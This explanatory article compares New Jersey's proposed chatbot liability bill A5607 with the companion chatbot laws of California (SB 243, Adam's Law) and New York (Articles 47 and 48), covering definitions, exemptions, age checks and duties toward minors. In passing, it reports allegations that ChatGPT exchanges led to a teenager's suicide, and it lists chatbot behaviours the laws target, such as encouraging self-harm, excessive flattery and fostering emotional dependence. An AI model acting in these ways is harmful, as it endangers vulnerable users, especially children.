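# New Jersey's chatbot bill A5607 compared with the companion chatbot laws of California and New York

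## The three states' measures and where each stands

The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are general-purpose assistants. State lawmakers in the United States have so far worried mostly about companion chatbots, which are generally defined as chatbots that can sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user, though each state words its definition differently. Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

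New Jersey is not among the twelve. Its pending bill, Assembly Bill A5607, takes a different approach. It would treat chatbots as products, make the companies that provide them liable for injuries to users even if the companies took all reasonable care, and restrict what the companies do with users' conversations. One committee of the Assembly, the legislature's lower house, has approved the bill, which still needs to pass both houses and be signed by the governor.

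### The claim about New Jersey's bill

In November 2026, legal and general news outlets began to distinguish A5607 from the laws already in effect. On 9 November the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that helped write the bill's template, reposted the opening of an article from the National Law Review, a legal news site. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* repeats the article's headline, which presents strict liability as the bill's main feature.

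In *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, published in Newsweek, Giella (2026) wrote that California's SB 243 and New York's AI companion law concentrate on chatbots designed for social or emotional relationships. A5607 would apply a stricter liability framework to customer service, productivity and other general-purpose chatbots. It would bind developers as well as businesses that only distribute a chatbot or make one available. On this account, New Jersey's bill would cover far more than the other two states' laws and make it much easier for an injured user to win a case.

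Giella was more careful, calling the bill broader than "some measures" elsewhere. That caution matters because her comparison covers only the older law in each state. By 17 November the governors of California and New York had each signed a second, stricter law to protect minors, and her article mentions neither. At least one of these laws may narrow the gap. Brinsa (2026) argues in the commentary *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the definition in New York's new law can also cover general-purpose assistants.

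### Four legal terms

Suppose a phone charger overheats and burns its owner's hand. Under a negligence rule, the owner has to show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by skipping a heat test. Strict liability doesn't require carelessness, so a manufacturer that ran every sensible test can still owe the owner money. In an ordinary product liability lawsuit, however, the owner generally has to prove that the charger was defective.

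The other two terms, private right of action and statutory damages, concern rules that a legislature writes in advance. Say a state requires a heat warning on every charger, and a company leaves it off. Often only a public official, typically the state's attorney general, can sue the company. A private right of action lets individuals sue too. Statutory damages are a sum fixed by the statute, which a buyer can recover without proving a loss of that size. A buyer who lost little because of the missing warning could still recover $1,000. California's SB 243 has both features. Users harmed by a violation can seek at least $1,000 for each one, according to *Looking ahead to 2026*, a summary by the law firm Olshan.

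A5607 would let an injured user sue over the injury without having to show carelessness. It would also let a user harmed by a breach of certain of its rules sue over the breach.

### Two laws in force, two signed, one proposed

| Measure | State | Key dates | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 47 of the General Business Law | New York | Became law in May 2025; took effect 5 November 2025 | In force |
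| SB 243 | California | Governor signed 13 October 2025; took effect 1 January 2026 | In force |
| Adam's Law (SB 1119) | California | Governor signed 10 September 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July 2027 | Signed, not yet in force |
| Article 48 (S9051-B) | New York | Governor signed 28 October 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Signed, not yet in force |
| A5607 | New Jersey | Sponsors introduced it 5 October 2026; first committee approved it 19 October 2026 | Proposed; before the Assembly Appropriations Committee at the last report, on 17 November |

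New York moved first. State senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced two chatbot bills in the 2024 session, and legislators included provisions from both in the state budget the following spring, creating Article 47 (Gonzalez, 2025, *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*). *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, describes Article 47 as the first state law to require safeguards for AI companions. Olshan calls California's SB 243 the first, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed it about five months after New York acted.

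California and New York both took up companion chatbots again within about a year, this time focusing on minors. In California, Adam's Law replaces SB 243's rules for minors. Some guides are out of date on this point. For instance, Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* was written when SB 1119 was before an Assembly committee and lists it as pending.

New York's second law was harder to pass. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, acknowledged significant opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Bores argued for the measure by pointing to the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that his exchanges with ChatGPT led to his suicide. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October. The law bars twelve categories of chatbot features for minors. Companies got about nine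 weeks to comply, a short period that LaCasse noted in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, a report for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

Through 31 December 2026, two laws are in force to compare with New Jersey's A5607. From 1 January 2027, four will be in force, although most of the duties in Adam's Law will not apply to companies in California until July.

### The model bill behind A5607

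A5607 began as a template that three advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and the children's group Fairplay, published in January 2026. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) was written for any state legislature to adapt, with brackets where local law had to go in. Its central idea is that chatbots are "products, not people", and that a company should be held responsible when its chatbot harms someone, as it would be for a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails in a crash.

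The authors made the template deliberately broad. They accept that children are especially vulnerable, but they also cite lawsuits over harm to adults, and they wrote it to protect all users and cover all chatbots. This breadth distinguishes the template, and A5607 after it, from the companion chatbot laws. Besides addressing liability, the authors wanted to stop companies from using conversations to target advertising, limit user profiling, and keep chatbots from posing as doctors or lawyers. They borrowed existing legislative language where they could and, with recent industry lawsuits against technology laws in mind, tried to draft something that would survive a constitutional challenge. They do not claim that it would solve every harm, and they stress that it would not outlaw chatbots.

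EPIC reports that more than 70 organisations have endorsed the model, an unusual mix that includes National Nurses United, the National Farmers Union, Oxfam America and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The text has more than one version. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026) adds safety-by-design requirements for features likely to cause minors serious harm, such as compulsive use or emotional dependence.

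An earlier Illinois bill, H.B. 5044, used only the model's liability section, and Kara Williams, one of the model's three authors, testified for it in May, according to EPIC (2026). NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, objected that a chatbot keeps changing and its effects depend heavily on the user, unlike a brake pad, which stays the same after it leaves the factory and fails in foreseeable ways. The same objection applies to A5607, which centres on the same theory of liability.

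The New Jersey bill differs from the template, however. The template's January text would let companies keep a user's chat log, the record of what the user entered and what the chatbot answered, for up to ten years, while A5607 would allow two. A provision in the template may therefore differ from what New Jersey legislators have proposed.

### A5607 in the New Jersey Assembly

Assembly members Cody Miller, Marisa Sweeney and Joe Danielsen sponsor the bill, with Anthony Angelozzi as co-sponsor. They introduced it on 5 October 2026. Two weeks later it came before the Assembly Public Safety and Preparedness Committee, which Danielsen chairs.

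Pizarro (2026) reported on the committee session for the political news site Insider NJ in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill*. Danielsen presented A5607 as a way to treat chatbots as products under the state's liability framework and to ensure that providers take care not to injure users. That last aim slightly understates the bill, because a duty to take care is a negligence standard, and under A5607 a company could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care.

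Supporters came mainly from the groups behind the model bill. Beverly Brown Ruggia, speaking for the Consumer Federation of America and New Jersey Citizen Action, told members that chatbots affect people of all ages and that the state could not rely on technology executives' promises. Williams testified again, this time for the whole package, and said that the privacy limits and the liability framework mattered equally, according to EPIC's account the next day. In its written testimony, EPIC listed suicide, violence, sexual exploitation, financial scams and unhealthy emotional attachment among the harms, and called chatbots "almost entirely unregulated". That exaggerates the situation for companion chatbots, since other states had passed laws on them by October, but it is a fairer description of general-purpose chatbots and of New Jersey.

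The members were more divided than the witnesses. Antwan McClellan, a Republican, voted against the bill. Paul Kanitra, also a Republican, abstained after complaining of "cavemen" who hadn't discovered fire themselves and now wanted to stamp it out. Carol Murphy, a Democrat, said she had reservations but voted yes "for now", in Pizarro's paraphrase. The committee also left some practical questions open, including the bill's geographic scope, which matters because a company in one state can offer a chatbot to users in all of them.

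The committee approved A5607 by five votes to one, with one abstention, and sent it to the Assembly Appropriations Committee the same day. The full Assembly has not voted on the bill. The online summary of Pizarro's article wrongly says the Assembly passed it, but the headline and the article correctly say a committee did.

The bill was still in the Appropriations Committee on 17 November, the date of Giella's report. The committee can advance it unchanged, amend it or take no action. If the bill advances, it goes to the full Assembly, then the Senate, and then Governor Mikie Sherrill, who can sign or veto it.

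A5607 has no known companion bill in the Senate, an identical text that supporters often introduce so that both houses can work on it at once. The closest Senate bill is S4474, on safety requirements for operators of AI companions, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 18 June (LegiScan, *Legislative Research*, 2026). It predates A5607 by more than three months and covers a narrower subject.

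Two other Assembly bills are also easy to confuse with A5607. Sweeney also sponsors A4732, which would require AI companion operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) shows that it moved to a second committee in March. A5090, the GAI Accountability Act, was introduced in May and was still in committee in November. It would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct, including offences against children, but a company could defend itself by showing it had made reasonable efforts. Under A5607, reasonable efforts would not protect a chatbot provider from liability for a user's injury.

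## Which chatbots and which companies are covered

California's SB 243 and New York's Article 47, the two laws in force, both regulate companion chatbots. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, while New York's depends on what its maker designed it to do, so a product can count as a companion chatbot in California but not in New York. The difference hardly matters for an app that sells virtual romance, but it matters a great deal for ChatGPT and other general-purpose assistants, which some users treat as friends even though their makers sell them as tools.

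### Five measures, four definitions

SB 243 covers AI systems that converse in ordinary language, give adaptive, human-like responses, and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The definition also mentions human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship over several conversations. It does not define "social needs", and it applies regardless of why a company built the chatbot. Adam's Law, which takes effect in 2027, keeps the same wording, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen.

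Fewer products meet the test in Article 47. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), the section that fixes the law's scope, limits it to systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" with a user. Friendship counts as well as romance. The system has to simulate the relationship by doing three things:

- retaining information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalise the conversation and keep the user engaged
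- asking emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user
- keeping up an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The three criteria are joined by "and", so a chatbot must meet all of them. A chatbot that remembered every conversation and discussed a user's marriage every night would still fall outside Article 47 if it never brought up feelings unprompted.

Article 48 drops the relationship test from 1 January 2027. *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". This includes Article 47's AI companions and any other system that fits the description, even if it does not act as a companion. Brinsa's statement that this definition "can reach" general-purpose assistants is cautious, since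 ChatGPT and Claude meet every part of it.

New Jersey's proposal is broader still, although its exact wording is less certain. The official statement on A5607, which Pizarro reproduced, refers to chatbots without defining them. The January text of the model bill from Fairplay and its partners defines a chatbot as "any artificial intelligence, algorithmic, or automated system" that generates information by text, audio, image or video "in a manner that simulates interpersonal interactions or conversation". Fairplay's June version keeps this definition. New Jersey's sponsors may have changed it, but Giella reports broad coverage that includes Claude and ChatGPT, as one would expect if they had kept it.

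The model bill's definition also covers technology that Article 48 leaves out. Article 48 applies only to systems that use generative AI. An older website bot that matches keywords to stock answers doesn't use it, but is still an automated system that imitates a conversation. Its owner could argue that a bot which only retrieves answers does not "generate" information, but that would be difficult because the rest of the model bill's definition is so broad.

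### How the exemptions differ

Both states exempt ordinary business tools, and their lists look similar until one compares the conditions.

| Type of system | SB 243 (in force) and Adam's Law (signed, from 2027) | Article 47 (in force) | Article 48 (signed, from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Exempt if "used only" for this | Exempt if a business uses it solely for this or strictly to give information about its products and services | Exempt if available solely for these purposes and unable to respond on other topics |
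| Productivity, research and technical help | Exempt if "used only" for productivity and analysis "related to source information", internal research or technical assistance | Exempt if "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance | Exempt if available solely for these purposes and unable to respond on other topics |
| Internal business use | Exempt if "used only" for a business's operational purposes; Adam's Law adds chatbots that employers provide to their own personnel | Exempt if a business uses it solely for internal purposes or employee productivity | Exempt if a business uses it and it is available solely for internal purposes or employee productivity, with no limit on topics |
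| Video game characters | Exempt if limited to the game and unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct | No exemption | No exemption |
| Voice-controlled speakers | Exempt if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce outputs likely to elicit emotional responses | No exemption | No exemption |
| College chatbots | Adam's Law only: exempt if solely for educational use | No exemption | No exemption |

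The model bill contains no exemptions, and the official statement on A5607 mentions none. But the statement is only a summary, so the bill itself could have some.

Suppose a shoe shop's website uses a bot built on a general-purpose model to handle orders and returns, and a customer asks it for advice about a break-up. Under Article 47, the shop keeps its exemption because the test is how the shop uses the system, and it still uses it solely for customer service. California's "used only" wording is less clear, because the customer has used the bot for something else. Under Article 48, the shop loses the exemption if the bot is able to answer the question, even if nobody ever asks it. The shop would have to build a bot that refuses such questions, which is harder than labeling it "customer service only".

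The productivity exemptions differ in the same way. In New York's Article 47, "primarily" allows a product to have other uses, and "marketed" means that the company's advertising helps decide whether the law applies. A general-purpose assistant that its maker promotes as a research and writing tool therefore has a good case for exemption. That case does not carry over to Article 48, which uses Article 47's definition of an AI companion but has stricter exemptions. California's wording is ambiguous because "related to source information" might qualify both "productivity" and "analysis" or only "analysis". If it qualifies both, the exemption may cover little more than tools that work on documents or data a user supplies.

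New York does not exempt game characters or smart speakers, but its law covers them only if they meet the definition in Article 47 or Article 48. Few would meet Article 47's. Article 48's expressly includes interfaces that work through sound, so a speaker running a generative assistant would qualify. A game character that uses generative AI to produce its lines would also qualify.

### Four systems under each measure

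The table below shows how the definitions and exemptions apply to four common kinds of product. The answers for A5607 assume that it kept the model bill's definition and added no exemptions.

| System | SB 243 (in force) and Adam's Law (signed, from 2027) | Article 47 (in force) | Article 48 (signed, from 1 January 2027) | A5607 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic companion app | Yes | Yes, if it has all three features | Yes | Yes |
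| General-purpose chatbot | Disputed; probably yes if it remembers past conversations | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Shop's customer service bot | No, if used only for customer service; disputed if it also builds a rapport with customers | No | Yes, unless it is unable to respond on other topics | Yes |
| Workplace coding assistant | No, if staff use it only for work | No | No | Yes, if it works through conversation |

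Only the companion app falls under every measure. Even so, its developer could remove the unprompted emotional questions, keep the memory and the intimate conversation, and argue that Article 47 no longer covers the app.

Article 47 probably does not cover general-purpose chatbots, because of its design test and its exemption for research and efficiency tools. It could still cover a particular product. If a company gave its assistant a persona that checked in on users' moods and followed up on their personal lives, it would be hard to deny that the company had designed a relationship.

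The coding assistant is outside Article 48 only because a business uses it for its employees' work. If the same company sold it to students at home, the assistant would need the exemption for technical assistance, which would require that it be unable to respond on anything else. A5607 would cover both versions. It might not cover a tool that only completes lines of code, because that doesn't simulate a conversation.

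### Is ChatGPT a companion chatbot in California?

Shortly before Governor Newsom signed SB 243, the lawyers VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter (2025) argued in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that, contrary to the usual description of the bill, it could apply to many products nobody would call companions. Their main example is a hotel's virtual concierge that takes bookings, chats in a friendly way, remembers returning guests and asks about their earlier stays. Booking rooms is customer service, an exempt purpose, but the hotel also wants guests to enjoy the conversation and keep it going. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the concierge meets social needs and is no longer "used only" for an exempt purpose. The lawyers apply the same reasoning to shopping assistants, banks' financial wellness bots and "study buddies" on education sites.

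Of these examples, a study buddy that encourages a lonely student through the term plausibly meets a social need, but a shopping assistant that remembers a customer's shoe size and says hello does not, at least on any ordinary meaning of the words. The lawyers also suggest that companies document a chatbot's primary purpose as customer service or technical support. That would help more in New York, where Article 47 uses the word "primarily", than in California, where the exemption uses the word "only".

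The case for covering general-purpose chatbots is stronger than the case for covering shop bots, because general-purpose chatbots can't use the business exemptions. People use ChatGPT for homework, recipes and advice about heartbreak, not only for productivity. Eichen and Leong conclude that the definition shared by SB 243 and Adam's Law is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots. They read it as covering a chatbot that can recall a user's past interactions and meet the user's social needs when prompted, even if the company didn't intend it as a companion.

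Giella's narrower view that both older laws focus on chatbots designed for relationships is accurate for Article 47, but California's definition does not include the word "designed". A company defending a general-purpose chatbot would do better to rely on the legislature's purpose. State senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker, who supported California's bill, spoke about protecting children, and Padilla cited teenagers who died by suicide after allegedly forming emotional relationships with chatbots. A court could decide that a law on "companion chatbots" shouldn't apply to every system that can say something kind.

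The exemptions make it hard to read SB 243 as applying only to products built for companionship, because the legislature would then have had little reason to exempt technical support bots and voice-controlled speakers. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that opposed the bill, also read it broadly. It warned that the bill could burden AI tools that were never meant to act like companions, as VonCannon and colleagues report. Opponents and lawyers who advise companies on compliance have an incentive to exaggerate a bill's scope, but the statutory text supports their view that this one covers general-purpose chatbots.

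In harder cases, whether SB 243 covers a chatbot may depend on whether it remembers earlier conversations. The law refers to meeting social needs "including by" showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Eichen and Leong treat the ability to recall earlier interactions as a requirement, which would exclude a chatbot that starts afresh each time. VonCannon and colleagues expect plaintiffs to argue that either human-like features or the ability to sustain a relationship is enough. The word "including" gives that argument some support, since it can introduce examples as well as requirements. The large assistants that now store details about their users probably fall under SB 243 on either reading.

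### Which companies owe the duties

Several companies can be involved in providing one chatbot. In the shoe shop's case, an AI developer might supply the underlying model, a software firm might build the chatbot, and the shop would put it on its website.

SB 243 places its duties on operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. A platform counts if it lets users engage with companion chatbots, so a social network that added one would qualify. Because the duties fall only on operators, a developer that never offers the chatbot to users has a good defence, though VonCannon and colleagues warn that consumers could sue developers too. Adam's Law also applies to operators.

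In New York, an operator is a business that provides the chatbot to a user, and Article 47 adds anyone who "operates for" the user. Both New York laws extend the term to a company's members, affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners, which makes it harder for a parent company to leave responsibility with a small subsidiary. Article 48 also defines a "responsible party", which includes any individual with authority over an operator's compliance, but none of the article's prohibitions or penalties uses the term.

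A5607 would bind more companies for each chatbot. The model bill defines a chatbot provider as any person "creating, distributing, or otherwise making available a chatbot", and Giella describes A5607 in nearly the same terms. The software firm and the shoe shop would both be providers. Under the model bill's wording, an app store that offers a chatbot for download would also be a provider, as perhaps would an employer that gives its staff a coding assistant. Ross Barnes, founder of the consulting firm Galahad, supported the product approach in an interview with Giella, arguing that a customer who gets bad advice cares about who is responsible, whether the advice came from a person or a model.

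The developer's position is less clear than the shop's. The model bill defines a "model" separately, as the system underlying a chatbot, and puts no duties on companies for creating models. OpenAI is plainly the provider of ChatGPT, but when it only supplies the model inside another firm's chatbot, it could argue that the other firm created the chatbot. An injured customer's lawyer would answer that supplying the essential component counts as "otherwise making available" the finished product. If A5607 uses the same wording, New Jersey's courts would have to decide which reading is correct.

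### Which users the measures protect

Both older laws protect adults as well as children, though they grew partly out of concern for children. SB 243 has basic safeguards for all users and a few more for those the operator knows are minors. Article 47 protects people of any age who use an AI companion in New York "for personal use". An employee who talks to one only for work does not count as a user under Article 47.

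Adam's Law and Article 48 are meant to protect minors, but they also affect adults. Under Adam's Law, an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that keeps children off its platform, Eichen and Leong explain, only has to check ages and publish a description of how it complies. Article 48 defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, which on its own would give operators a reason not to find out users' ages. Under the New York State Senate text, however, an operator may offer the restricted features only after it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor, so until then adults get the same chatbot as children.

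A5607 would protect everyone and further restrict the use of children's data. The model bill defines a user as "any natural person, regardless of age" and does not limit coverage to personal use, as Article 47 does. An employee using a coding assistant would therefore count as a user.

### Lobbying for exemptions

Companies have good reason to fight over definitions, since an exemption removes every duty. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that groups on all sides lobbied hard over California's SB 243 and a rival bill, AB 1064, and that some hoped to produce a model for other states. The trade association thought SB 243 was too broad, while the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the industry, called it "worse than doing nothing".

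A year later the contest had spread to other states. In September 2026, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to have chatbot safety rules written to exempt some of their key products. In the headline, NPR accuses Google of "pushing for loopholes".

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, published in March, reports that bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but that all except Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots that are part of another service. The exemption could excuse Google and Meta, which build chatbots into products people already use, while a company with a stand-alone chatbot would have to comply. The California and New York laws contain no such exemption, and neither does the model bill behind A5607.

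Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. The similar wording suggests coordination, as Transformer argues, but doesn't establish who drafted the exemption. Google did not respond to Transformer's questions about the exemption. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen any model bill. He said Google works with lawmakers on individual provisions and has been "consistent on what they want to see".

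## What California requires

SB 243, the California law in force as of December 2026, places only a few duties on companies that offer companion chatbots. Most are meant to stop users from mistaking a chatbot for a person or to get help to users who talk about suicide. Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed in September, adds many more duties starting in 2027, almost all of which concern users under 18.

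### SB 243's duties, in force since 1 January 2026

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) first requires an operator to give clear and conspicuous notice that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for a human. The law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and an operator could argue that nobody who installs an app with "AI girlfriend" in its name would take the chatbot for a human. *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, a client note by Levi, McTigue and Slawe of the law firm Skadden, suggests giving the notice anyway, because users can sue.

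Second, an operator must not let its chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must at least refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online. The law sets no standard for how well the protocol must work, so a company that had one could argue that it had complied even if its chatbot encouraged self-harm late in a long conversation.

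When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

- tell the user that they are interacting with AI, whether or not anyone would be misled
- remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

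Minors can easily miss out on these protections, because SB 243 doesn't require operators to ask users' ages, and an operator that never asks will often not know that a user is a minor. The rule on sexual content is also narrow. A chatbot that writes a sexual story with a 14-year-old may break neither part of the rule, because the story is not visual and doesn't tell the child to do anything.

Finally, operators must warn all users, wherever they use the service, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

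### What the public can learn about compliance

SB 243 gives the public two ways to check on operators: their published suicide protocols and their annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports are required from 1 July 2027, eighteen months after the law took effect. Each operator must report how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year, how it detects, removes and responds to users' suicidal ideation, and how it keeps the chatbot from responding with such content. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, and the office will post the data online.

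The referral figures will be hard to interpret. If one operator reports 40,000 referrals and another reports 4,000, the first might have more users, more users in distress, or a detector that wrongly flags song lyrics. User numbers would help separate these explanations, but the reports may include "only the information listed" in the statute, which does not list user numbers. The reports also won't show how many people in crisis never got a referral.

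### SB 300, an amendment that failed

Senator Padilla, who wrote SB 243, tried to strengthen its rule on sexual content in 2026. His SB 300 would have extended the rule from images to any sexually explicit material, according to the bill text on the legislation tracker GovBuddy (*SB 300*, 2026). Operators would have had to prevent such material, not just take reasonable measures against it. However, the bill was inconsistent about what an operator had to know about a user's age. The official digest referred to "constructive knowledge" that a user was a minor, which generally includes what an operator should have known, while the bill's text required "actual knowledge".

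SB 300 had little visible opposition. The Senate passed it 38–0 in January, and LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026) records a single vote against it in an Assembly committee in July. But on 30 August, the day before the session ended, an Assembly member had it moved to the inactive file, and it did not become law. The most likely reason is that Adam's Law, which the Senate gave final approval the next day, deletes the provisions that SB 300 would have amended.

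### Adam's Law and its start dates

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026), an article on the news site CalMatters, reports that the law had broad support, even from OpenAI. Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft unless it was amended, calling it too prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network warned of disproportionate costs for start-ups, according to *SB 1119*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that draft.

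According to the bill digests collected by CalMatters (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors. The legislature dropped that duty, and the final law instead relies on specific procedures and safeguards, which take effect at different times.

| Date | What changes for operators in California |
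|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | SB 243's three duties towards known minors end; operators must determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, child safety policies, crisis response, protective defaults, parental controls and limits on advertising and data use begin; annual reports under SB 243 also begin |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for operators to test their safety features with children and parents, and for the attorney general to open a public complaints system |
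| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first child safety audits of chatbots already available, for operators with at least $500 million in annual revenue |
| 1 January 2032 | The audit requirement extends to smaller operators |

### How operators must determine age

Few companies with adult customers will want to skip age checks and treat everyone as a child. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), their adult customers would get a chatbot with no memory and a two-hour daily limit until the operator actually knew they were adults.

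For apps, the check relies on a separate law, the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which takes effect in 2027. People will have to indicate their age when they set up a device, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Enacts Google-Backed Law for App Stores to Verify Age* (2025). The operating system or app store then sends the app a signal that places the user in one of four age groups (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and adult). Once a developer has the signal, the law treats it as knowing the user's age range, as Eichen and Leong explain, so the developer can no longer avoid its duties by not asking for the user's age.

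Someone who uses the chatbot in a web browser may send no such signal. The operator must then have reasonably determined that the user is not a minor, which is the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general proposed rules in May 2026 and was due to finish them by the end of the year. The proposed rules allow facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else, but they do not allow operators to rely on users' own statements of their age.

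Under the proposed rules, a 15-year-old can't pass as an adult by giving a false birth year on a website, but if he gives it while setting up his own phone, every app on the phone may receive a signal that he is an adult. The app route therefore works best when a parent sets up the phone. Apple, Google and other operating system providers have until 1 July 2027 to let people enter their ages on phones already in use, according to *California enacts its own internet age-gating law*.

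### Chatbots for children from July 2027

An operator that lets children use its chatbots must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified one. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator has to summarise its test results, cite the public benchmarks and research it used, and justify any decision not to run its own tests. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks and publish a child safety policy describing its protections. Companies update their models often, and any update that materially alters a chatbot's performance counts as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment.

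Children's accounts will start with four restrictions that only a parent can change:

- The chatbot doesn't carry memories from one conversation into the next.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session can last no more than an hour.
- Total use of the operator's companion chatbots can't exceed two hours a day.

If no parent has linked an account, the restrictions stay. The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. The law appears to allow memory by default for them if the operator has effective controls, such as ones that keep the chatbot from returning to risky topics. Parents of children under 16 must also be able to switch off access altogether.

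The law then lists fourteen kinds of behaviour that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. They include encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or drug use, and producing sexual material. Others concern the chatbot's relationship with the child. The chatbot should not express romantic interest in a child, so a romantic companion app could hardly offer its main product to children. It should not claim to have feelings or a special understanding of the child, or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support. It also should not flatter excessively, discourage breaks, or ask for purchases to keep the relationship going.

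Because Adam's Law requires only "reasonable measures," an operator that tested its chatbot properly could have complied even if the chatbot occasionally failed. Under New Jersey's A5607, the same operator could still be liable if a failure injured someone.

If an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, California's statute lets it either notify a linked parent, unless that would risk serious harm to the child, or connect the child directly to 988, the national crisis line, or an equivalent. This is less strict than Lecher's description, in which operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent, if practicable, and preserve the relevant records for at least three years.

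Adam's Law also bars operators from selling children's personal information gathered through the chatbot and from using it to target advertising in the chat. Operators may still show labelled advertisements based on interests a child expresses during the session.

### Audits for the largest companies

*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes Adam's Law as the only law in the country that requires independent audits of companion chatbot operators. Until 2032, the requirement covers only operators with at least $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. That probably excludes many specialised companion apps and includes the largest makers of general-purpose assistants, if their products count as companion chatbots.

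A covered operator must commission an audit every two years and before any substantial modification that its own assessment links to a higher risk for children. The operator sends the attorney general a summary and posts a shorter one online. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential.

The legislature wrote two versions of the audit section to account for AB 1405, a broader bill on AI auditors. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that AB 1405 became law, so the second version should apply. That version omits the first version's detailed rules on auditors' independence, presumably because AB 1405 covers them.

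### A six-month gap for known minors

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors from 1 January 2027, but their replacements don't take effect until 1 July. Under the text as signed, neither law will require an operator that knows a user is 15 to give break reminders or take specific measures against sexual content during those six months. The general notice, the suicide protocol and the suitability warning will still apply, as will other laws, such as those against child sexual abuse material.

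The new age requirement starts in January, before most of the protections for children take effect. Until those protections begin, an operator will have almost no child-specific duties, whether it determines that a user is a child or chooses to treat all users as children.

The gap looks accidental. Early drafts of SB 1119 left the SB 243 duties alone. The trade group TechNet complained that the two laws overlapped, which may explain why the legislature removed those duties. Few operators are likely to drop break reminders in January and build new ones by July, but a careless one could, and a parent who sued over it would have a much weaker case than in December.

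### Other California laws from 2026

Tobey and colleagues say a second law signed the same day as Adam's Law also amends SB 243, though they call the revisions in Adam's Law the most substantial. WilmerHale names two other important children's bills signed that day, neither specifically about chatbots. AB 1709 restricts addictive features on covered platforms for users under 16. AB 226 replaces the state's earlier code on designing online services for children with stricter rules on children's data, which could impose more duties on chatbot operators with young users.

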